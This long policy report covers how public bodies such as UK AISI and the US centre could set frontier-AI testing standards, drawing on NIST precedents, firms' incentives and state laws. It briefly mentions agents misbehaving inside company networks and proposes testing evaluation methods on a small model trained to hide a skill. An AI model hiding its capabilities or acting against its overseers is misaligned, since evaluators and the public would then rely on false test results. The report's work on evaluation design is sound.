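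The plan covers the whole of a model's development, not just testing before release. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. An agent that misbehaves inside a company's network can do damage months before anyone schedules a release test. But the plan is much broader than a single narrow problem, so the institute may have to pick a small part of it to get an agreed text soon.

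UK AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. This should make companies more willing to describe what they do, including what they do badly, but it also leaves them free to ignore the resulting best practice. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said the gaps in British policy included a lack of legal powers to get access to models and a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Best practice could give outside checkers a standard to check against, but it would not give them access to the models.

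The institute would also have to involve more than the leading developers if it wanted its best practice to become a consensus standard. Otherwise a standards committee might reasonably reopen every question, losing the time saved by starting informally.

OpenAI at least supports the general direction. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day before the prime minister's speech, calls for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and national and international standards that complement each other. It also says the United States should lead, which may be hard to reconcile with a British institute doing much of the drafting.

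### What the convening body needs

The centre first needs technical experts, because the companies know far more about their models than any government does. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes this gap as an obstacle to enforcing rules, and it affects voluntary standards too. If a company claims that ten attempts would be impossibly expensive, somebody at the centre must be able to judge whether that is true. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against stretching them over too many tasks. Standards work could overstretch them, since the people best able to write a test are also the ones running urgent tests before a launch.

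The centre also needs secure computers. Some tests require the model's weights, and a centre that stores the weights of several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target for foreign spies. Containment matters just as much. After its July incident, UK AISI needed several of its teams and help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre before it could resume most testing. If the body running a trial has to stop for weeks, the other laboratories may have to wait, and the company may have changed the model by the time the trial restarts.

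Confidentiality is necessary because a useful trial exposes failures. A laboratory will be reluctant to share logs of a test its staff misconfigured if a competitor or journalist might read them. The Canadian institute has advised the international network to publish methods and withhold only dangerous details. For a trial, the centre might publish every score and setting under code letters and tell each laboratory only its own letter.

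Independence is the hardest of these to secure. The centre must be able to publish a result that embarrasses a company, a minister or itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an honest broker, partly because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. But it relies on American companies for the models it tests, and it lost early access for 17 days because of the White House's request. If one side can cut off its access so easily, it may struggle to insist on an unwelcome rule.

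### CAISSI's money and leadership

The American centre has better access to American companies, but it is short of money and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to an Associated Press story of November 8, 2026, carried by ABC News. One director lasted only days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

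A temporary leader can keep a testing programme going, but setting standards is harder because it takes years and depends on promises about how the centre will treat people's confidential information and objections. A company might hesitate to rely on a promise from a leader who also runs the rest of NIST and could soon hand the centre to someone the company doesn't know.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre still put its name to the October practices on incidents and released a draft on measuring uplift in November. Congress was asking about its reports on how safely particular systems performed. If the centre publishes advice on testing but not its own tests, it is asking others to be more open than it is. The reports also matter for standards because they let outsiders see how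 the centre's methods work on real models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre reports informally to the White House. Some critics fear that this could let political considerations affect decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The story does not give an example of the White House changing a finding. But standard-setting depends on trust, and a foreign institute or a smaller developer could reasonably wonder who had approved a draft.

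Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument because the centre has only $10 million a year. Companies are more likely to send senior engineers to a meeting, and other agencies to lend their experts, if they believe the White House cares about the outcome. The benefit would be greatest if the White House supported the work in public and did not interfere with the test results. An informal reporting line gives no assurance of that, since outsiders cannot see what the White House and the centre tell each other.

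### The CAISI+ proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the American centre, then still called CAISI, into a "CAISI+" with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, roughly 7 to 16 times the current one. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million. If the Associated Press comparison is right, UK AISI spends about $80 million a year, so an annual budget in the lower half of the proposed range would roughly match it.

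The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff, with special hiring rules and higher salaries to compete with AI companies. It would also pay for a computing facility cut off from outside networks and built to resist attacks by foreign states. The facility could be fairly small. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough for testing, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Securing the facility would be the hard part. The memo also cites a warning that neither existing data centres nor AI companies can yet keep out the most capable governments.

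Most of this would help with standards, but they are not the proposal's main purpose. In the memo, rigorous benchmarks and protocols are meant to create confidence across the industry, as NIST's encryption standards did. But its staffing breakdown covers research, security operations, policy and support, with no separate group for drafting standards or running trials between laboratories. Without such a group, urgent tests would probably take up the new staff's time as well.

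The memo would formally bring the centre closer to the president by making its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the right to call emergency meetings. In return, Congress would authorise the centre for five years and receive annual reports, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three years. That seems better than an informal arrangement, because a statute would define whom the director advises and Congress could ask what happened. But a director who briefs the president on emergencies may still be reluctant to publish a finding that the president dislikes.

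The memo suggests that partnerships with technology companies could offset part of the cost, but this would create a different conflict. Companies can reasonably lend computing power or engineers for a trial, but a centre that needed their money to pay its staff would be in a weak position to reject their objections. Public funding avoids most of this difficulty, even when a company has lobbied for it, as OpenAI did when it asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

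The memo proposed taking the first steps immediately so that the larger centre could be fully working by early 2027. In November 2026 the budget was still $10 million. But the centre can start on standards without the full proposal. It could run a first trial with an open-weight model and moderately difficult hacking tasks, which would avoid the risk of stolen weights and the need for the most secure computers. A few engineers, some rented computing and three willing laboratories would probably be enough to find out whether a draft standard brings the laboratories' scores closer together.

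## Technical standards that public bodies brought about

NIST has several times got companies to accept a common standard or test that it could not impose on them. The closest precedents for AI are a public contest to choose a cipher, a continuous test of face recognition software, and a scheme for certifying encryption products. NIST also once let the NSA supply a component that probably contained a backdoor, and AI testers can learn at least as much from that failure.

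### An open contest for a new cipher

In the 1990s, banks and government agencies encrypted data with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose keys had become too short to be secure. In 1998 a machine built to crack DES found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another. The US government already had another cipher, SKIPJACK, but its design was classified, and it came with a system that let officials with a court order recover the key and read the message.

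Few customers wanted products that used the government's secret cipher, SKIPJACK, and its key-recovery system. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) reports that American companies expected foreign buyers to refuse such products, and that researchers objected to a secret design they could not examine. The government asked five outside experts to inspect SKIPJACK, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Their report changed few minds, though the design did look strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors of the NSA's AI benchmark could also fail to persuade people, though SKIPJACK's key-recovery system gave them a reason for distrust that a benchmark does not.

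NIST did nearly all its work on the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public. In January 1997 it asked for comments on the requirements before it asked for any designs. Participants at a workshop that April agreed on the key lengths, which removed an old source of suspicion, since critics had complained about the length of DES keys since the 1970s. In September NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher. It accepted 15 entries from companies and academics in twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). It then published the designs and asked people to attack them.

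Designers had good reason to look hard for faults in rival ciphers, because breaking one improved their own chances. By March 1999 researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidates. NIST picked five finalists that August and published all 136 sets of comments it received on them. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became a federal standard in December 2001.

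Openness created trust because nobody had to take NIST's word for the cipher's strength. Anyone with the skill could try to break it, and everyone else could see that many skilled people had tried and failed. They could also check that NIST had kept to the rules it announced beforehand. The choice of Rijndael also helped, since some people in Europe had predicted that NIST would favour IBM, its old partner on DES. At a conference panel, representatives of the other four finalists all named Rijndael as the best cipher apart from their own, provided it got more rounds of scrambling, though NIST did not change the number of rounds.

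NIST also declined to give the finalists numerical scores. As Nechvatal and colleagues explained, people disagreed about how much weight each criterion deserved, so any total would have been open to dispute. Instead, the selection team made an overall judgement and published its reasons. Companies that cannot agree on a numerical threshold for AI might still accept a decision made this way.

People can still test AES. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on a version of the cipher shortened to seven rounds; the full cipher has at least ten. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The same project halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was still reviewing. Such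 a flaw is much easier to fix during the review than after companies have built the scheme into their products.

NIST had no money to pay outside researchers. Smid, who was responsible for the AES project at NIST, writes that it offered designers prestige and gave other cryptographers material for their papers. Companies stood to gain a strong, royalty-free cipher for products they could sell anywhere. By 2021 NIST had validated more than 5,770 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over 30 years. A NIST-sponsored study estimated the net benefit to the economy at $250 billion. It reached that figure by extrapolating from 169 survey responses to whole industries, and the 74 organisations that gave usable numbers accounted for only $845 million of it.

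AI developers mostly lack the incentive that companies have to agree on an encryption standard. Two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if both use the same cipher, so each company that adopts AES makes it more useful to others. An AI developer that uses its own hacking test can sell its model as easily as one that uses a common test. The people who compare models gain most from a common test, so developers will need other reasons to adopt one.

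### The random number generator with a probable backdoor

A few years later NIST was much less careful. In 2006 it published a standard for random number generators, which produce the secret keys used in encryption. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can defeat most of the encryption that relies on it. The NSA supplied one of the four generators, Dual_EC_DRBG, and chose two constants in it, P and Q.

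P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. To produce output, it calculates *s*Q and releases most of the digits of the result. It then calculates *s*P to get its next secret number. If P and Q are random, the output does not reveal what comes next. But suppose that whoever chose them made P equal to *d*Q, and kept the number *d* to themselves. Then

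*s*P = *s*(*d*Q) = *d*(*s*Q).

That person can work out *s*Q from the output by guessing the few missing digits. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict everything the generator will produce from then on.

NIST learned in 2005 that such a backdoor was possible. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was not properly random, which should have been enough to disqualify it. NIST kept it at the NSA's urging. This history comes from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review that includes reports by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a backdoor. He believed NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, partly because NIST had no specialist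 in elliptic curves.

A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether an algorithm contained a backdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could contain one. Similarly, AI testers who run secret questions on a developer's computers should ask whether the developer could keep copies, not only whether it would.

In September 2013, news reports based on leaked NSA documents made the suspicion hard to dismiss, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) also recounts a report that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. In April 2014, NIST removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the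 lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014).

NIST then changed how it writes cryptographic standards. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it (NIST, 2015). It also planned to hear appeals from people who thought it had broken its own procedures, and to hold open competitions where experts had not yet agreed on an approach. It put another $6 million into cryptographic security and began reviewing its agreement with the NSA. These changes should make it easier for NIST to reject the NSA's advice, although for the classified AI benchmark the NSA decides and NIST only advises.

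### The unexplained seeds

The NSA had also supplied the numbers behind the elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard of 2000, which now protect much of the web. Each curve is defined by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a public scrambling function, so the NSA could not simply pick the curve it wanted. But it never explained where the seeds came from. According to Felten, the NSA could still have cheated if it secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak. It could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, which would take about a million attempts on average.

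In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The usual story was that an NSA employee had made them from a forgotten joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked Anthropic's account by writing his own version of the procedure, and paid the reward he had announced three years earlier.

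This makes a backdoor much less plausible. The procedure yields only about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, whereas somebody searching for a one-in-a-million curve would have had to discard far more. It does not quite prove the NSA's innocence, because Valsorda could not explain why the NSA had skipped the other half of the usable seeds, and somebody could in principle have tried many different clock times.

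The suspicion did less practical harm than one might expect, since most researchers already trusted the curves and companies used them widely. But it lasted for decades, and in 2014 Felten urged NIST to generate a new set in public. A short explanation in the original standard, with enough detail for others to reproduce the seeds, could have prevented most of the suspicion.

Many choices in an AI test, such as allowing ten attempts instead of five, will look arbitrary to outsiders. The people who make them should write down their reasons at the time. A written explanation matters even more for AI tests than for seeds, because a sensible threshold cannot be chosen by rolling dice in public, as acceptable seeds could have been.

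### Face recognition software and hidden photographs

NIST's face recognition tests are closer to AI evaluations, because NIST runs companies' products itself. A developer submits its software, and NIST tests it on photographs the developer has never seen and publishes the error rates. NIST uses the same photographs and scoring for every product in a category, so buyers can compare the products directly.

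*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a main collection of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. With a collection that large, NIST can distinguish between products whose error rates differ by a fraction of a percentage point. By contrast, in a hacking test with 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by ten percentage points.

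Many companies take part in NIST's facial recognition tests. In 2019, the test of searching for one face among many covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and a university, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. By February 2023, it had covered more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, and the best had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in police photographs, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported. ID Tech (2024) described the participants as a substantial majority of the industry.

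A good result helps sell the product. ROC (2025) used its results to advertise itself as the leading American-made option, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said its results confirmed its leadership. NIST reports several categories, so more than one company can usually claim first place in at least one of them. A small developer can also use the results to show that it beats a famous competitor, without persuading each customer to run a trial. Once most competitors take part, a company that stays out may have to explain why.

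Developers have kept submitting new algorithms to NIST despite unflattering results, such as those in its December 2019 study, which compared error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms. According to NIST, they can submit only once every four months in the main categories. This limit probably makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error against the hidden photographs.

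NIST sets no pass mark, so an airport and a police force can look at the same error rates and each decide what they will tolerate. An AI centre could also start by publishing comparable measurements while governments and companies are still arguing about thresholds.

Frontier models are much harder to test like this. Each pair of photographs either shows the same person or does not, whereas a model's hacking score depends partly on how hard the testers try. A face recognition program is also much easier to hand over than a frontier model's weights. Face recognition companies want high scores, but few AI developers would want the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

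A ranking of safeguards would give developers a better reason to enter. NIST could report how many hours skilled testers needed to break each company's safeguards, and each would want the longest time. NIST would have to test the version on sale, because a prototype might have stronger filters than the model customers get.

### Certifying encryption products

FIPS 140 is the federal security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a product. A vendor hires a government-accredited private laboratory, which tests the module against published requirements and sends its report to a validation programme run by NIST and a Canadian agency. Government reviewers question the laboratory about the report and issue a certificate once they are satisfied. Vendors go through this largely because, as Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* notes, new federal business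 depends on a current certificate.

Private laboratories let a small government office supervise a large market. Lawlor (2025), who works with one such laboratory, estimated that about 15 people were running the whole validation programme, with 236 modules in process. Vendors pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories some reason to be lenient. Government review is a useful check on this, but the staff could not keep up with the reports.

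ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reported a wait of nearly two years before a review began. The whole process took 18 to 30 months and could easily cost more than $200,000. In 2024 the programme started issuing interim certificates to shorten the queue, but Lawlor said they had made little difference. Government shutdowns made the delays worse. One in October 2025 partly disrupted the programme, and *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* (Paley, 2013) described how an earlier one had stopped validations altogether.

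The queue has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 24, 2026 included 182 modules, 12 of them waiting for a review to begin. Eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had waited between 11 and 16 months. A shortage of reviewers may not be the reason, because a review cannot start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee. Around 50 more modules were waiting for a laboratory to respond to reviewers' comments.

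Even without a long queue, certification takes months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later it was still at the comment stage. NIST is working with laboratories and vendors to automate more of the process, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*.

A certificate shows that a module follows the standard, which is not much help if the standard is wrong. More than 50 certified modules included the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and vendors who wanted it validated had to include the NSA's constants. Accredited AI laboratories could make the same kind of mistake by correctly running a test that misses the danger.

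### Changing models and sensitive results

Ciphers and encryption modules change slowly enough for long reviews, but frontier AI models can be replaced before such a review ends. If GPT-5.5 had entered an 18-month certification process on its release date, the certificate would have arrived in October 2027, more than a year after OpenAI replaced the model. A certificate tied to an exact version of a model could also discourage developers from fixing it. OpenAI might have been slower to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent if every change had required a new review.

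A centre could avoid much of this by certifying laboratories instead of models. Every year or two, it could give each laboratory a model whose abilities it already knew and check that the laboratory followed the agreed method and got about the right result. Approved laboratories could then test new models in weeks. The centre would review only a sample of their reports, so a small staff would be less likely to delay launches.

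Secrecy is harder to deal with in AI testing than it was in the AES competition. Cryptographers could safely publish attacks on the candidate ciphers because nobody was relying on those ciphers yet. Publishing a working jailbreak for a model already on sale could help an attacker the same day. Test questions also become less useful once they are known, whereas a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows its design.

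A centre could still hold an open contest for testing methods. Researchers would submit procedures for measuring a model's hacking ability, and others would try to show where those procedures fail. The contestants could test the procedures on a small, harmless model trained to hide a particular skill, and see which ones find it. Nobody would need to publish a dangerous question or hand over a frontier model.

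NIST's AES team worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in one of the candidate ciphers, which would force NIST to reject it without explaining why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed this but found no good solution, and that NIST went ahead and hoped it would not happen, which it never did. An AI centre cannot count on avoiding this problem, because its testers are looking for dangerous results and will sometimes find them. Before the first test, the centre should agree with developers on who will learn of such a result and how much to tell the public.

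## Why firms join shared testing and why they stay out

A developer gains less from adopting a shared security test than from adopting a shared cipher, so its decision to join depends on what else it stands to gain or lose. Two simple games show when firms only need somebody to choose a test and when they also need a reward or a penalty.

### Free-riding and matching

Suppose two AI developers are deciding whether to put their models through a thorough outside test. Testing costs a firm 3 but makes a disaster less likely. A disaster at one firm could turn customers and governments against the whole industry, so each firm that tests produces a benefit of 2 for itself and 2 for its rival.

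If both firms test, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither tests, each gets 0, so both would prefer that both test. But if only one tests, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, while its rival gets 2 without testing, which economists call free-riding. Whatever its rival does, a firm is better off by 1 if it doesn't test.

| What the firm does | Its payoff if the rival tests | Its payoff if the rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
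| Stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Tests | 1 | −1 |
| Tests and gets a members-only benefit worth 2 | 3 | 1 |

With the members-only benefit, a firm is better off by 1 if it joins, whatever its rival does. Any such benefit worth more than 1 would make joining the better choice, and so would a fine of more than 1 for staying out.

With more firms, each gains more when all of them test, but a firm still does better by dropping out. With five firms, each gets 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 if all of them test, and a firm that drops out while the other four test gets 2 × 4 = 8.

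Firms may be more willing to test if they expect to face the same choice again, as AI developers do with every new model. Suppose both firms would stop testing for good once either of them skipped a test. Skipping then gives a firm 2 once and nothing afterwards, while continuing to test gives it 1 every time. A firm does at least as well by continuing if it values each next release at least half as much as the present one. But the threat of ending testing deters skipping only if rivals can see who skipped, and developers often don't say publicly which models an outside centre tested.

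In the matching game, both firms are willing to test, but they gain only if they use the same test, because only then can customers and governments compare the results. Each prefers its own test, which its staff already know how to run. If both use firm A's test, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If both use B's, the payoffs are reversed, and if they use different tests, both get 0. Once each expects the other to use A's test, neither gains by switching. A convener such as CAISSI can therefore settle which test to use by announcing a choice, even if it has no power to punish anyone. It needs the firms' trust, because its choice decides which firm gets the higher payoff.

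Agreeing on how to record a model's version, how many attempts to report or what counts as an incident is mostly a matching problem, since these rules add little expense once a firm is already testing. Paying for weeks of expert attacks, holding back a launch and keeping safeguards strict enough to annoy customers create something closer to a free-riding problem. Thresholds involve both, because firms may want comparable thresholds but a lenient one saves money. A firm that has agreed to a strict threshold might therefore still ignore it when a result is inconvenient. A convener without legal powers will probably have more success with reporting rules than with a rule that firms must wait for a result before launching.

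The numbers in these games are invented, and real developers already do a lot of testing for their own benefit. The free-riding game is about the extra testing they would do if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute.

### What a firm gains by joining

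Help from government experts is the clearest members-only benefit, because a company must share its unreleased model to get it. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI said no private company could replicate the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, or its secure computers. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that this help can be valuable, although that case depended more on skill than on classified information. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that government testers would need security clearances and interagency data-sharing channels that do not yet exist in usable form. Until they do, a developer may hand over its model and get less classified insight than it hoped for.

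A developer could also save work by taking one test instead of many. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, made this case for OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer. Developers were then going through government cyber tests before the federal framework was ready, and he wrote that the experience had shown the need for "a consistent and repeatable approach". He also argued that a patchwork of state laws takes up developers' resources, especially at small companies. A shared test saves work only if the authorities accept its result in place of their own tests. If four authorities each still require their own three-week test, a shared test adds to the developer's work.

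Lawyers also say that joining could help a firm show a court that it took reasonable care. Voluntary schemes that attract most of an industry tend to become a standard of care, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Suppose somebody uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. If every other developer runs a certain test before release, the hospital's lawyers will ask why this one did not. A developer that ran the test and acted on the result would have a much stronger defence.

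How much testing helps a firm in court depends on the law. The Institute for Security and Technology asked whether compliance would be a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability, or merely evidence of due care. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours, and Amodei also thinks that obeying safety rules should not by itself protect a company. Europe is moving towards strict liability for products, under which an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Those rules start on December 9, 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evidence of careful testing should help less under strict liability, though it might still help a developer argue that its product was not defective. Testing can also hurt a firm in court, because if the firm finds a fault and releases the model anyway, the results are evidence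 against it.

Public contracts could be a stronger incentive, because an agency can refuse to buy from firms that stay out. Federal buyers already do this with encryption products. OpenAI's blueprint would bar agencies from running frontier systems on government computers unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for public buyers to require outside audits, with the strictest rules in fields such as health and defence. It also suggests that government contracts should require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask about testing. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but using contracts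 in this way has worked elsewhere.

California has begun using its buying power through a certification scheme for AI vendors. Ropes & Gray cites the scheme as an example of how a rule for one group of suppliers can set expectations across a market. For frontier AI at the federal level, most such uses of buying power are still proposals. They would also have little influence on a developer that earns nearly all its money from private customers.

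Reputation matters to those customers and, perhaps more, to the researchers whom developers compete to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

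This claim comes from a chief executive describing his own company's success, so it deserves some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Shared tests bring a further problem, because a company no longer stands out for taking a test once all its rivals take it too. The main effect on reputation is then a penalty for the last few firms that stay out, unless the results are public and some firms do visibly better.

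Finally, firms may join to avoid stricter laws. Federal legislation had largely stalled by late November 2026. However, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House might be hostile to it. A working voluntary test would let companies argue that a law was unnecessary, or at least influence what one required.

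This incentive has the same weakness as the free-riding game, because if voluntary testing persuades Congress not to legislate, the firms that stayed out escape the law too. Legislators could threaten to regulate only the firms that had not joined, but that requires a law precise enough to distinguish them. The threat of a law also gives companies that want one no reason to join, and by the end of November several leading developers had said they did.

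### State laws and the European code

Three US state laws and a European code already press the largest developers to test their models and explain how they did it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own ways of managing risk, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The paper predicts that this approach will produce evidence for better laws later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

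According to Lehane, the three laws all require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and arrangements for accountability, and Illinois added independent checking. The laws differ in details that matter for compliance. California requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York will require them within 72 hours when its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

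A common standard could help most with those audits. If an auditor can check a company only against the company's own framework, it can report that the company ran the tests it promised, but a company that promised very weak tests would pass. With an agreed method, the auditor could also judge whether the tests were any good. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for common audit standards that work across jurisdictions, so that a developer would not have to repeat an audit for each one. But the Institute for Security and Technology warned that industry can shape a single set of standards more easily than several.

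The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds pressure from outside the United States. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's blueprint notes that American companies have signed. The code does not specify how to measure its risk tiers, so a published test with a fixed scoring rule could be very useful to a signatory.

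These laws also partly change the firms' incentives. A firm that must test anyway cannot save the cost by leaving the work to a rival, so the main question left is which test to use, and a convener is well suited to settling that. But a firm that may choose its own test can still choose a cheap one.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that existing laws, codes and voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. These differences make shared testing harder. A centre that wants companies to adopt its test might do well to first ask the authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union what each would accept.

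### What joining costs

Delay is probably what developers fear most about shared testing. In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The government's early-access window lasts up to 30 days, which is over two thirds of six weeks. It need not delay a launch by 30 days, since engineers can prepare while testers work, but a serious fault found on day 25 could easily cause a longer delay.

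A delay hurts a company much less if its rivals have to wait too, which is an argument for bringing in every leading developer at once. It also explains why a company might support a rule for everybody while declining to go first. Anthropic has gone first in one respect. It said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A company can probably manage a two-week wait alone, and the experiment may show whether a longer one is bearable.

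If one centre tests every model, its backlog becomes another source of delay. OpenAI proposes a legal deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if the centre had not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the testing requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest. It suggested a limited extension instead. That seems a better default for a dangerous model, though developers would want assurance that the deadline could be extended only once.

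Developers also worry about leaks. An unreleased model is among the most valuable things a company owns, and testers may also see its filters, internal rules and training methods. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the executive order's protections for intellectual property before joining, because the details were still negotiable. It also pointed out that the "trusted partners" who receive a model early might gain an advantage over their own competitors.

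Brundage and colleagues think auditors can see companies' secrets safely. For example, a few members of an audit team might read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement, while an AI system summarises material that nobody outside the company may read. They note that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and people hired to attack their networks. This is fairly reassuring about documents but less so about model weights, since a copied model can do damage that copied accounts cannot.

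Joining can also expose a firm's weaknesses. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish the centre's findings and how they responded, with redactions for security and trade secrets. A firm that published a bad result would lose sales it might have kept by staying quiet. The Institute for Security and Technology was more worried about excessive secrecy, because firms could cite security or trade secrets to redact almost anything. It proposed that companies file the full report confidentially with a regulator, which could check what they had left out of the public version. That would limit the harm to honest firms while preventing others from hiding everything.

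The last cost weighs more heavily on small firms than on large ones. Suppose it takes $5 million a year to meet a standard, mostly for specialist staff and secure computers. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same point about Amodei's proposals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

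One solution is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It also covers only developers that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The startup in the example would be exempt no matter how large its model is.

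Sacks was still not satisfied in October, when a bill that he described as written by Anthropic was circulating. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He has a point about the compute threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold will catch more developers every year. But if the bill kept the revenue and spending tests from the June proposal, most startups would stay outside it. Congress could also let an agency raise the compute threshold as the frontier advances.

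Even a well-placed threshold makes it harder for a startup to grow into a frontier developer, because crossing it brings audit and testing duties. The Institute for Security and Technology compared these duties to a "tollbooth". Who pays for the assessments matters as much as where the threshold is set. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thought government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. If the government also paid for them, the startup would avoid the assessor's fee but would still need people to prepare the model and answer questions.

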